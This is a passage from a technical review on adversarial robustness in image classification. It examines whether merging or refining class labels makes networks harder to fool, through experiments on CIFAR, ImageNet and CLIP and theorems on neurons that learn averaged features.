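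An attack succeeds only if it moves a picture into or out of class 1, so networks with fewer classes get no automatic advantage from having fewer boundaries. Any difference between the nine networks must come from where training put the boundary around class 1.

Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six improved robustness only a little, but cutting them further to four or two made the networks significantly more robust. Fooling the two-label networks also took larger perturbations on average than fooling the ten-label ones. The two-label networks were more robust even where their clean accuracy was slightly lower, so fewer ordinary mistakes don't fully explain their advantage.

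This is the best evidence that fewer classes make a network more robust. It is consistent with the dropped-class experiments, which used standard training and had different flaws.

### What else changes when classes merge

The networks still differ in one important way, which is that the merged class grows as the number of labels falls. It holds 10% of the pictures with ten labels, 50% with six, 70% with four and 90% with two. This growth can move the boundary around class 1 for a reason unrelated to robust learning.

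An ambiguous picture might be a dog with probability 0.40, a cat with probability 0.35 and an airplane with probability 0.25. A network that has learned these probabilities and has all three labels predicts "dog", the most likely label. A network with only "dog" and "other" predicts "other", because cat and airplane together have a probability of 0.60. Both networks correctly choose their most likely label, but the two-label network predicts "dog" only when its probability is above one half, so its dog region is smaller.

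When the region for class 1 is smaller, perturbations can more easily move dog images out of it but less easily move other images into it. As shown earlier, this can raise overall robust accuracy when nine in ten test images are not dogs. The effect should be strongest when the merged class is very large, which is also where Qian and colleagues saw most of the gain.

Qian and colleagues report only a combined robust accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown. They rebalance the two classes when training binary networks for their combined model, but don't mention doing so in this experiment. A useful test would merge the classes into two groups of five, which would reduce the number of labels while keeping the two classes balanced.

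Weaknesses in the attack are less likely to explain the result, because the flaw that Robey and colleagues described in cross-entropy attacks would make the many-label networks, rather than the two-label ones, look more robust than they are. PGD could still be failing more often on the two-label networks for some other reason, and a test with AutoAttack would help rule this out.

The results also come from one dataset, one architecture and one training budget, and they cover only the l2 norm. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about a network with 1,000. If the curve is already nearly flat between six and ten labels, going from 1,000 to 500 might make no measurable difference.

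### Evidence since 2020

No independent replication of this experiment appears to have been published. Newer work bears on the question only indirectly.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that ordinary output layers become easier to attack as the number of classes grows. Such a layer computes the score of each class by multiplying the picture's feature vector z by a reference vector w for that class. If an attacker changes the features by a vector e, the score changes, relative to its original size, by

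$$\frac{\lVert e \rVert \, |\cos\gamma|}{\lVert z \rVert \, |\cos\theta|}$$

where γ is the angle between e and w, and θ is the angle between z and w. The ratio is large when z and w are nearly perpendicular. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Wang found an average angle of 67° between a picture's features and the reference vector of its own class, and of 90° for the other classes. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the scores are therefore very sensitive in relative terms.

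But a score near zero can double and still be far below the highest one. The prediction changes only when another class's score overtakes the highest, which depends on absolute changes in the scores. Wang's own results also give the argument little support. He replaced the output layers of existing robust networks with a layer that compares distances, which should help most when there are many classes. For the three training methods he tested on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, and each method gained less with 100 classes than with ten. This doesn't refute the argument either, because the distance layer is worse at separating many classes, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

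Vision-language models offer a different way to vary the number of classes. CLIP, a widely used example, compares a picture with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". As *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes, the user supplies K class names, and the model computes a similarity $s_i$ between the picture and the text for each name. The probability of class i is then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j)}$$

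Changing the number of classes only requires a different list of names, with no retraining.

Published results for the same model on several datasets don't follow the number of classes closely. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) includes results for TeCoA, a version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
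|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 62.1% | 38.4% | 62% |
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 101 | 71.7% | 55.5% | 77% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 102 | 36.8% | 21.9% | 60% |
| ImageNet (varied objects and animals) | 1,000 | 34.9% | 18.9% | 54% |

ImageNet has the most classes and the lowest robust accuracy. But robust accuracy is 2.5 times as high on Caltech101 as on Flowers102, which has almost the same number of classes. It is also higher on Caltech101 than on OxfordPets, which has about a third as many. The classes in Caltech101 are very different objects, while those in Flowers102 are flower species and those in OxfordPets are pet breeds. This fits the idea that how similar the classes are matters more than how many there are, although the images also differ between datasets.

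A better test with CLIP would keep the pictures fixed and lengthen only the list of class names, for example by attacking the same dog and cat pictures with 2, 10 and 1,000 names. Robust accuracy against an ideal attack could only stay the same or fall as the list grew, because each new name adds a possible wrong answer and removes none. The size of the fall would measure the effect of the extra boundaries alone, which Qian and colleagues removed from their comparison.

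## Why can finer labels raise clean accuracy yet lower robust accuracy?

Qian and colleagues repeated their experiment with two to ten labels under standard training. Networks with more labels were about as accurate on the class-1 question as networks with fewer, or slightly more accurate. Under adversarial training, by contrast, robust accuracy had fallen as the number of labels increased.

Finer labels raised clean accuracy under one kind of training and lowered robust accuracy under another. The two figures come from different networks, so they don't show that any one network got better on ordinary images and worse on attacked ones. The robust figures are also for an l2 budget of 1, twice the training budget. The difference may be smaller at the training budget, because the advantage of Qian and colleagues' combined binary models also grew when the test budget exceeded the training budget.

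Ma and colleagues compared an ordinary network trained on fine labels with a model in which a separate network, trained only on coarse labels, chooses the coarse class. All the networks had adversarial training. They tested both models on coarse classification, such as animal versus vehicle, using attacks aimed at classes outside the correct coarse group, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Coarse classes | Clean accuracy, fine / coarse labels | Robust accuracy, fine / coarse labels |
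|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 97.5% / 95.6% | 72.0% / 79.5% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 5 | 86.1% / 89.2% | 42.2% / 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 69.8% / 66.2% | 24.0% / 24.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with fine labels was more accurate on clean images and less accurate on attacked ones, as Qian and colleagues would expect. On the 25-class subset, it was less accurate on both. The difference in robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 is too small to be meaningful, since Ma and colleagues attacked only 1,000 images there. The two models also had different architectures. With TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training, the gap in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 7.5 points to 1.5.

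### Two intuitions in one formula

Finer labels give a network more information, but a network with coarse labels has an easier task and trains on the same task it is tested on. Qian and colleagues conclude that the extra information matters more under standard training, while the easier task matters more under adversarial training.

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* splits the training loss in a way that shows both effects. Let $p_y$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct fine class, and P the total probability that it gives to all fine classes in the correct coarse class. The cross-entropy loss for that picture is then

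$$-\log p_y = -\log P \; - \; \log\frac{p_y}{P}$$

The first term is the loss on the coarse question. The second measures confusion within the coarse class, which doesn't count as an error in the test. Suppose the question is "dog or not a dog?" and a network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.2 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for airplane. The probability of "not a dog" is 0.8, so the first term is 0.22. The second is 0.47, so about two thirds of the loss comes from confusing cats with airplanes.

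A network with merged labels trains on only the first term. For a network with fine labels, the second term can help by ruling out solutions that separate the coarse classes using coincidental patterns in the training images. It can also hurt if reducing fine errors leads to more coarse ones.

### When finer labels help on clean pictures

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, measured the effect of finer labels under standard training. They trained the same architecture on either coarse or fine labels and scored both versions on predicting the coarse labels.

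| Question | Fine labels | Trained on coarse labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ten animal groups | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| CIFAR-100, all 20 groups | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

Fine labels halve the number of errors on CIFAR-10, although the gain in accuracy looks small. Training with fine labels on only 40% of the pictures also gives higher accuracy than training with coarse labels on all of them, on CIFAR-10 and on the fruit and vegetable task.

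Chen and colleagues think that fine labels make a network learn more features. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, a network can separate cats from dogs by whiskers alone, and it will fail on a cat whose whiskers are hidden. A network that must also separate Persian from Siamese cats has to use ears, tails and fur, which help it recognise the cat with hidden whiskers. Adding a layer to the coarse-label network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 98.50%, which suggests that fine labels don't help simply because the extra outputs make the network more flexible.

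How much fine labels raise accuracy depends on how the coarse classes divide the fine ones. When Chen and colleagues grouped airplanes, cars, cats and deer against the other six CIFAR-10 classes, fine labels raised accuracy from 93.44% to 96.22%, a much larger gain than for animals against vehicles. They define the average confusion ratio as the average confusion between fine classes in different groups divided by the average confusion between fine classes in the same group. Fine labels generally helped more when this ratio was high, meaning that easily confused classes were in different groups.

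Fine labels helped less when there were more coarse classes. On CIFAR-100, they added 2.7 points with five coarse classes, 2.0 with ten and almost nothing with 15 or 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network with many coarse classes already has to learn enough features. The gain also depends on accurate fine labels. Randomising 1% of them within their coarse class cut the CIFAR-10 gain from 0.78 to 0.52 points, and randomising 10% turned it into a loss of 0.30 points.

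The experiments in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* used mostly very small networks, and fine labels often lowered their accuracy on the coarse classes. Fine labels tended to help when a network had many parameters per training image. When it had few, training with fine labels reduced coarse accuracy even on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Fine labels also did worse when most of the boundaries between fine classes were irrelevant to separating the coarse classes, which the paper calls high boundary redundancy.

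Ten classes form 45 pairs. The class-1 question, "dog or not a dog?", has a lot of redundancy because 36 of these pairs lie entirely inside "not a dog" and need not be told apart, compared with 21 pairs that share a group when the classes are split into animals and vehicles. This may be one reason why the clean gain in Qian and colleagues' experiment was so slight.

Finer labels can also help under natural distribution shift. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that networks pre-trained on finer ImageNet labels were more robust when classifying wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras. This differs from adversarial robustness because the changes in the pictures arise naturally, without an attacker searching for the worst one.

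### First hypothesis: the training attacks aim at the wrong boundaries

It is less clear why finer labels would lower robust accuracy under adversarial training. The three explanations below are hypotheses, and existing experiments test them only indirectly.

The loss formula suggests that finer labels change which attacks the network trains on. In adversarial training, the attacker perturbs each picture to raise the whole loss, including the term for confusing fine labels within the same coarse class. Eight of the nine wrong labels for a cat are also "not a dog", so the attacker can often raise the loss most by making the cat look like a frog or a deer. The network then trains on few cats perturbed towards "dog". With only the labels "dog" and "not a dog", every attack on a cat pushes it towards "dog".

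This applies only to pictures outside class 1. For a dog picture, the second term is zero because the coarse class "dog" contains a single fine class, and the attacker lowers the probability of "dog" in both networks. If the hypothesis is right, merging labels should mainly protect pictures outside class 1, such as cats and airplanes. The growing size of the merged class could also protect those pictures, but it would probably make dog pictures easier to attack. Measuring robust accuracy separately for class 1 and the rest would therefore also help distinguish these two explanations.

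Untargeted attacks tend to produce wrong labels from the same coarse class as the correct one. Ma and colleagues examined the images that an adversarially trained network misclassified under PGD. On CIFAR-10, 76% of the wrong labels belonged to the correct group, animals or vehicles, compared with about 50% if the errors were random. On CIFAR-100, with 20 groups, the share was 39%, compared with about 5% for random errors.

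On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues aimed each training attack at a random class outside the image's coarse class. Robust accuracy on the coarse labels fell from 24.0% to 21.0% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and from 42.9% to 38.5% at an l2 budget of 0.5. It should have risen if training attacks that stay within the coarse class were what weakened the network.

That result counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because the network may have trained on weaker attacks. A random target is often a very different class that the attacker cannot reach within the budget. We would expect training on weaker attacks to raise clean accuracy, and the network's clean accuracy on the coarse question did rise, from 69.8% to 75.0%.

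Ma and colleagues also tried adding a second copy of the coarse loss to the ordinary loss, and used the combined loss for both training and attack. On CIFAR-10, this network kept 81% accuracy on the coarse question under an untargeted attack on the combined loss, but only 22% under attacks aimed at each outside class in turn. The corresponding network trained with the ordinary loss kept 77% under the aimed attacks. The gap of almost 60 points between two attacks on the same network suggests gradient masking, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether better-aimed attacks would help.

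A cleaner test would be to train a ten-label network on attacks that maximise only the first term of the formula, while still updating its weights on all ten labels. If its robust accuracy rose to that of the two-label network, the attacks' objective would be the likely cause of the gap; otherwise, the cause must lie elsewhere.

### Second hypothesis: the network runs out of capacity

A network trained on ten labels has to learn many boundaries that don't affect the test result. Standard training only requires it to put each picture on the correct side of these boundaries. Adversarial training also requires it to keep the boundaries at a distance from each picture, which may require a more complicated function. A network large enough for ten labels in standard training might then be too small for adversarial training, like the small networks that failed to fit their fine labels in *The Advantage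 of Fine-Grained Training*.

If so, finer labels should do less harm as networks get larger. Qian and colleagues varied the number of labels only with ResNet-18, so that experiment can't test this. When they later combined binary classifiers into a multiclass model, l2 robustness improved much more for a small convolutional network than for ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. This fits the hypothesis, but the combined model has about ten times as many weights as the single network, so its gain could come from size alone.

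The CIFAR-10 result of Ma and colleagues is harder to explain by a lack of capacity. Their ten-class network, a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million parameters, was less robust at distinguishing animals from vehicles than their two-class network, a ResNet-10 with 4.9 million. If size were the main limit, the network four times as large should have had spare capacity.

Robust accuracy on the training pictures would be more informative. If the ten-label network does worse than the two-label network even on those pictures, it is failing to fit the data, plausibly because its capacity is limited. Qian and colleagues note that adversarial training can bring training error close to zero, but they don't report training error for each number of labels.

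### Third hypothesis: robust learning needs more data per class

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 77 papers on how training data affects robustness, concludes that a network needs more training pictures to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, which may be enough to learn what cats look like but too few to learn where a robust boundary around them should go. Merging nine classes gives the network 45,000 pictures with the same label.

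Qian and colleagues also observed that adversarially trained networks fit their training pictures but generalise poorly to attacks on new ones, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But class 1 has 5,000 pictures however many labels there are, so merging labels doesn't give the network more examples of dogs.

The experiments on clean accuracy are also evidence against the hypothesis that robust learning is simply learning with too little data. Under standard training, fine labels helped most when images were scarce, because they ruled out some of the solutions that fit the training set by accident. If the hypothesis were right, finer labels should help robust training more than they help standard training. The hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why this benefit disappears under attack, so it is the least convincing of the three.

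Repeating the experiment with training sets of different sizes would test whether finer labels lower robust accuracy because each class has too few pictures. If so, the difference between two and ten labels should shrink as the number of pictures per class grows. Equal robust accuracy on the training pictures, with a difference only on new ones, would also favour this explanation over limited capacity.

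### Object parts

If extra information were itself harmful under adversarial training, other detailed annotations, such as part labels, should be harmful too. Part labels mark which pixels show an animal's head, body or tail, without adding to the classes the network chooses between.

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin (2022) trained a network to divide an object into parts and a very small classifier to identify the object from those parts. The combined model had higher clean and robust accuracy than a ResNet-50 on all three datasets. At equal robustness, its clean accuracy was up to 15 points higher. Both the architecture and the labels changed, so either could explain the gain.

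Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Their annotators marked the parts in 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a separate network then estimated the parts in the remaining training pictures. They trained two ResNet-50s adversarially at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. One had small extra layers that learned to predict the parts during training. They removed these layers before testing, so both networks then had the same architecture.

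Part labels raised clean accuracy from 67.1% to 67.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.1% to 39.1%. Robust accuracy also rose from 12.6% to 13.6% at 8/255 and from 21.6% to 24.3% against l2 attacks, which neither network had trained on. The gain averaged 1.5 points over four kinds of attack, more than the half-point margin of error that Xiao Li and colleagues give for such averages.

The gain depends on which pictures are used and how the part-predicting layers are attached, though. With only the hand-marked pictures, robust accuracy fell to 33.0%. Three other ways of attaching the layers gave 36.9% or 37.1%, also below the robust accuracy of the network without part labels.

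The network in this experiment learned from the part labels, but the training attacks maximised only the loss for the object's class, so the attacker could not waste any of the perturbation budget on making a head look like a tail. If the first hypothesis is right, this is why part labels could help where finer class labels did harm. Training against attacks that also maximise the part loss would test this directly.

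### Soft labels and appended labels

Human soft labels would add information without adding classes. They record how people's answers split, so a blurred picture might be labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. These labels could help a network learn which pictures lie near the boundary between the tested classes, and the first two hypotheses give no reason to expect harm from that. It is still unknown whether they help or hurt under adversarial training.

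*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from another kind of label. Amerehi and Healy added entries to each ImageNet label that name the transformation applied to the image, and gave these entries 3% of the label's weight. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs with adversarial training at an l-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Compared with the same training without the extra entries, clean accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.3% and robust accuracy from 29.7% to 67.3%.

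Amerehi and Healy's robust accuracy figure is probably far too high. The best of the seven ResNet-50s that Xiao Li and colleagues compared reached 13.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of 8/255, although it had trained on perturbations only half that size. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, while Amerehi and Healy used only 40-step PGD.

The extra outputs may have weakened the attack, because PGD can raise the loss by moving probability to an output that names a transformation, without ranking any wrong object class above the right one. An attack that compares only the scores of the 1,000 object classes would show how much of the gain is real.

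## Why do some studies find that finer labels make a model more robust?

Qian et al. found that finer labels lowered robust accuracy under adversarial training. But Sanyal et al. and Li et al. found that networks given standard training on finer labels were harder to fool about an input's coarse class.

Sanyal and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of tree. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels and another on the 20 group labels. To get a group prediction from the fine-label network, they added the scores of the five classes in each group and took the group with the highest total. They attacked both networks with PGD, and the attack caused fewer errors in the fine-label network at every maximum perturbation size they tried.

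### Boundaries that are too simple

Sanyal and colleagues think that standard training favours simple decision boundaries, even when a more complicated boundary would stay further from the data. They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. One class lies in small balls around (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other lies in small balls around (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on.

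A straight line halfway between the two rows separates the classes perfectly, and it passes 0.35 from every centre. Another perfect classifier divides the plane into unit squares, one around each whole-number point, and alternates the labels like the colours of a chessboard. Its boundaries are 0.5 from every centre. If the balls have a radius of 0.2, the points nearest the boundary are 0.15 away from it with the straight line and 0.3 away with the chessboard, so the chessboard classifier withstands perturbations twice as large.

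With two labels, the line is enough to separate the classes, so standard training need not produce a more complicated boundary. If every ball has its own label, the network must also separate balls in the same row, which a single line can't do. Merging the labels afterwards leaves a boundary made of pieces that each separate two particular balls.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this by training networks on such data. Standard training on two labels left the narrowest margin around the balls. Giving each ball its own label widened the margin, but not as much as adversarial training on just the two labels did.

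Their theorem about this example shows that a large enough perturbation can fool any straight-line classifier that fits the training data, but it guarantees this for only 0.05% of inputs. The pictures of the trained networks' boundaries are better evidence that the effect can be large.

### Neurons that learn averages

Li and colleagues give a more precise account in *Feature Averaging*. They assume that the data form k clusters in d-dimensional space. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are perpendicular to one another. Each picture is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus independent standard normal noise in each coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two coarse classes, positive or negative, and the classes contain similar numbers of clusters. For example, the clusters could be cats, dogs, cars and ships, and the coarse classes "animal" and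 "vehicle".

The network has one layer of m positive neurons and m negative ones:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{+,r} \cdot x + b_{+,r}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-,r} \cdot x + b_{-,r})$$

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The network predicts the positive class if f(x) is above zero. Training uses only the two coarse labels and adjusts the weights w and constants b by gradient descent, starting from very small random values.

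Theorem 4.5 in the paper describes the result. With high probability, the weights of every positive neuron end up close to

$$\lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{d}$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and λ is a number that grows during training. Every positive neuron thus points towards the average of the positive centres, and every negative neuron towards the average of the negative ones. The clean accuracy of this network is almost perfect, but its robust accuracy is almost zero for l2 perturbations of a size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$.

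In their proof, Li and colleagues track the network's weights through training. After the first update, every positive neuron responds to every positive training picture. Each later update adds a multiple of every positive picture to the neuron's weights, with larger multiples for pictures that the network fits badly. Li and colleagues prove that the network fits all the training pictures about equally well throughout, so the multiples are nearly equal. Each positive neuron's weights therefore grow towards all the positive centres at nearly the same rate.

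Earlier work had come close to this result. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved that standard training on clustered data produces networks that generalise well but are easy to fool, even though a robust network of the same kind exists. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectured that the neurons learn averages, and Li and colleagues proved this for a slightly simpler network.

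### The attack, with numbers

Suppose d is 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 pictures, and there are ten clusters, five in each class. We can ignore the noise, because it is almost perpendicular to all the centres and changes the scores by only a few percent. Up to a constant factor, the trained network then compares two scores, and counts a negative score as zero:

- The positive score is $x \cdot (\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_5)$.
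- The negative score is $x \cdot (\mu_6 + \dots + \mu_{10})$.

A picture at the centre $\mu_1$ has a positive score of 3,072 and a negative score of 0. The attacker adds the perturbation

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{10}\left(\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_5\right) + \frac{1}{10}\left(\mu_6 + \dots + \mu_{10}\right)$$

which moves the picture slightly away from all five positive centres and slightly towards all five negative ones. Each of the ten parts changes a score by 307.2. The positive score falls by 5 × 307.2 to 1,536, and the negative score rises to 1,536. The scores are now tied, so any further movement in this direction changes the prediction.

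The length of ρ is $\sqrt{d/10}$, or about 17.5. The perturbation is short because its ten parts are perpendicular. Their effects on the scores add up in full, but the total length grows only with the square root of the number of parts. With more clusters, the attacker can split the perturbation into more parts and make it shorter.

A robust classifier could do much better. Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, about 78.4, so the midpoint is $\sqrt{d/2}$, about 39.2, from each. A classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest centre has its boundaries at this distance. No classifier can keep its boundaries farther than this from every centre, because the line between two centres of different classes must cross a boundary, and the crossing is within 39.2 of one of them.

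Averaging therefore makes the classifier less robust by a factor of 2.2 in this example, which is far too little to explain the weakness of real networks. The averaged classifier fails when the perturbation reaches 32% of a centre's length, whereas Cui and colleagues fooled networks that classify birds with perturbations averaging about 1% to 2% of a picture's length. To reach 2% by averaging alone, the model would need 2,500 clusters. Real pictures may well contain many more useful features than there are class labels, but ten labels can separate only a few of them.

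### What finer labels change in this model

Li and colleagues then trained a network on the cluster labels instead of the coarse ones. It has k outputs, each with its own neurons, and it turns the outputs into probabilities. To predict the coarse label, it adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. According to Theorem 4.7, gradient descent now makes each neuron point towards a single cluster centre, because the loss raises output j only on pictures from cluster j. The clean accuracy is again almost perfect, and the network withstands almost all perturbations up to a size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, however many clusters there are.

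The theorem describes how robustness changes as the number of clusters grows, and its constants are too loose for small cases. The proof covers perturbations up to $\sqrt{d}/10$. For d = 3,072 this is 5.5, less than the 17.5 needed to fool the averaged classifier with ten clusters. Both theorems also require d to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the unstated constant is 1.

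Finer labels don't guarantee robustness on their own, either. In Proposition 4.8, Li and colleagues construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but still mixes the features. The score for each cluster uses the weights

$$w_j = \mu_j + \sum_{l \in J_s} \mu_l$$

where $J_s$ is the set of clusters in the same coarse class as j. For a picture at $\mu_1$, the score for cluster 1 is 2d, the other clusters in its class score d, and those in the opposite class score 0. The network therefore picks the right cluster, but a perturbation of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still change the coarse class. In the example with ten clusters, if the highest score decides, 27.7 is enough. Both this network and the robust one fit the fine labels, and only the way gradient descent moves the weights from a small starting point leads to the robust one.

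It is also possible to get separate features without finer labels. Min and Vidal changed the neurons so that their response to a picture x is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)^p}{\lVert w \rVert^{p-1}}$$

with p above 1. This weakens the response of a neuron to pictures at a large angle to its weights. A neuron that points towards the average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, and p = 3 reduces its response to a fifth of what an ordinary ReLU neuron would give.

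Min and Vidal conjecture that such a network learns the individual centres from coarse labels alone when p is at least 3, and simulations support this. They prove that a classifier with separate centres and p of at least 2 stays correct for perturbations up to about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 39.2 in the example. In this model, robustness depends on which features the neurons learn, and finer labels are one way to influence that.

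### Digits and photographs

Li and colleagues also compared coarse and fine labels on real images. For MNIST, the coarse labels were odd and even digits. For CIFAR-10, they were the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 on the two coarse labels and another on all ten, both with standard training. They attacked the networks with PGD, using a range of l2 budgets and, in a separate test, l-infinity budgets. The ten-label networks had higher robust accuracy on both datasets and in both norms.

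Both questions put similar classes in different groups, separating cats from dogs, automobiles from trucks, and the digit 4 from the digit 9. Chen and colleagues found that fine labels help most on clean pictures when classes are grouped this way, so part of the gain in robustness may come from fewer ordinary mistakes. But the groups in CIFAR-100 contain similar classes, and with all 20 groups Chen and colleagues found almost no gain on clean pictures. Fewer ordinary mistakes are therefore less likely to explain what Sanyal and colleagues found.

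Li and colleagues looked for averaging directly by replacing the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small network like the one in their theorems. They trained the new part on either two or ten labels, then measured the angles between its weights and the average features of each class. The weights trained on two labels pointed about equally towards all five classes on their side, while those trained on ten labels pointed mostly towards one class each. A test on features from CLIP gave similar results.

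These tests show averaging only in the last layers, because a network trained with ten labels, or CLIP, had already separated the classes. In simulations, averaging required a small learning rate and small starting weights, but it persisted when Li and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 pictures.

Theorem 4.7 is about adding probabilities, but to merge the fine scores in the experiments, Li and colleagues added the raw scores of the five positive classes and subtracted those of the five negative ones. The two methods can produce different results. If one group has scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and the other has 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, the second group wins on total score, 12 to 10, but the first has 99.6% of the probability after conversion.

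Adding raw scores also gives up much of the robustness in the worked example. Suppose each neuron has learned a single centre. The attacker can tie the totals by lowering the score of the picture's own cluster by a sixth and raising each of the five opposing scores by the same amount. This takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/6}$, about 22.6, which is better than the 17.5 of the averaged classifier but well below 39.2. With many clusters, adding the raw scores of separate features is only about 1.4 times as robust as using averages. The experiments may therefore understate what finer labels can do, or the measured gain may have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

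Adding raw scores could also have weakened the attacks, because a sum of five scores can be much larger than a single score, and very large scores can cause gradient masking. Neither Sanyal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing with AutoAttack or another attack that avoids this problem.

### Three studies side by side

The studies differ in more than the training method:

| | Sanyal and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
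|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Standard | Standard | Adversarial, l2 budget 0.5 |
| Grouping | CIFAR-100, 20 groups of five similar classes | CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five; MNIST, odd against even | CIFAR-10, one class against the other nine |
| Merging of fine scores | Sum of raw scores in each group | Sum of raw scores for one group minus the sum for the other | None; the highest single score decides |
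| Successful attack | Changes the group with the highest total | Changes the sign of the difference | Moves a picture into or out of class 1 |
| More robust network | Fine labels | Fine labels | Coarse labels |

The results don't contradict each other, because no two of them cover the same case. Qian and colleagues also used standard training on networks with two to ten labels, but they report only clean accuracy. Attacking those networks with small perturbations would have shown whether finer labels help on the one-against-nine question too.

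The uneven grouping is an obvious suspect for the difference, but the averaging model gives no reason to expect it to matter. If a network learned averages for one cluster against nine, the same calculation would again give a perturbation of 17.5. (The theorem itself assumes classes with similar numbers of clusters, so it doesn't prove that the network would learn averages in this case.)

Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that the grouping isn't the whole explanation. They split CIFAR-10 fairly evenly, into six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and under adversarial training the model with a separate coarse network was still more robust.

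That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarse labels, though, because the coarse network doesn't decide the group by itself. The model multiplies its probability for each group by a second network's probability for each class within that group, and picks the class with the highest product. If the coarse network gives "animal" 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.4, but the second network gives the most likely animal class 0.3 and the most likely vehicle class 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.36, and the model predicts a vehicle.

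### How far the training method explains the difference

Standard training on coarse labels can produce boundaries that are too simple, and finer labels can correct this. Adversarial training also corrects it, because every step trains the model on attacks against its current boundary, and the loss stays high until that boundary moves. Finer labels therefore add less robustness to an adversarially trained model.

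In two of the experiments with artificial data, adversarial training on coarse labels gave most or all of the benefit of finer labels, which supports this account. Li and colleagues trained a network adversarially on the two coarse labels of their ten-cluster data. It was most robust when they trained with a budget of 40, close to the 39.2 at which the nearest-centre classifier fails. Its neurons moved towards separate centres, although less completely than those of a network given standard training on cluster labels, and it was nearly as robust as that network. In the example with balls in a plane, adversarial training on two labels worked better than finer labels.

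On real photographs, finer labels are no substitute for adversarial training. Ma and colleagues also tested standard training, and at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 their aimed attacks fooled both the fine-label network and the model with a separate coarse network on every CIFAR-10 picture. Any advantage of finer labels under standard training must therefore appear at smaller budgets.

The same experiment shows how easily a weak attack could produce such an advantage. Under an untargeted attack, the fine-label network kept 79.7% accuracy on the coarse task and the model with a coarse network kept 65.5%, so finer labels appeared to add 14 points. Under the aimed attacks, both fell to zero. Sanyal and colleagues avoided this mistake by attacking the merged scores, but very large scores may still have weakened their attack.

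On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. At a budget of 4/255, the fine-label network with standard training had 0% accuracy on the coarse labels, while the model with a coarse network had 8.6%. This difference is probably also due to a weak attack. At 8/255, attacking the whole model left it with 3.3% to 4.0% accuracy, but attacking only its coarse network left it with 0%.

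The difference in training can explain why finer labels stop helping, but not why they reduce robustness. Under the averaging model, if adversarial training already leads to separate features, a network with finer labels should be about as robust as one with coarse labels. The lower robust accuracy that Qian and colleagues found must therefore have another cause, such as training attacks aimed at irrelevant boundaries or too little network capacity.

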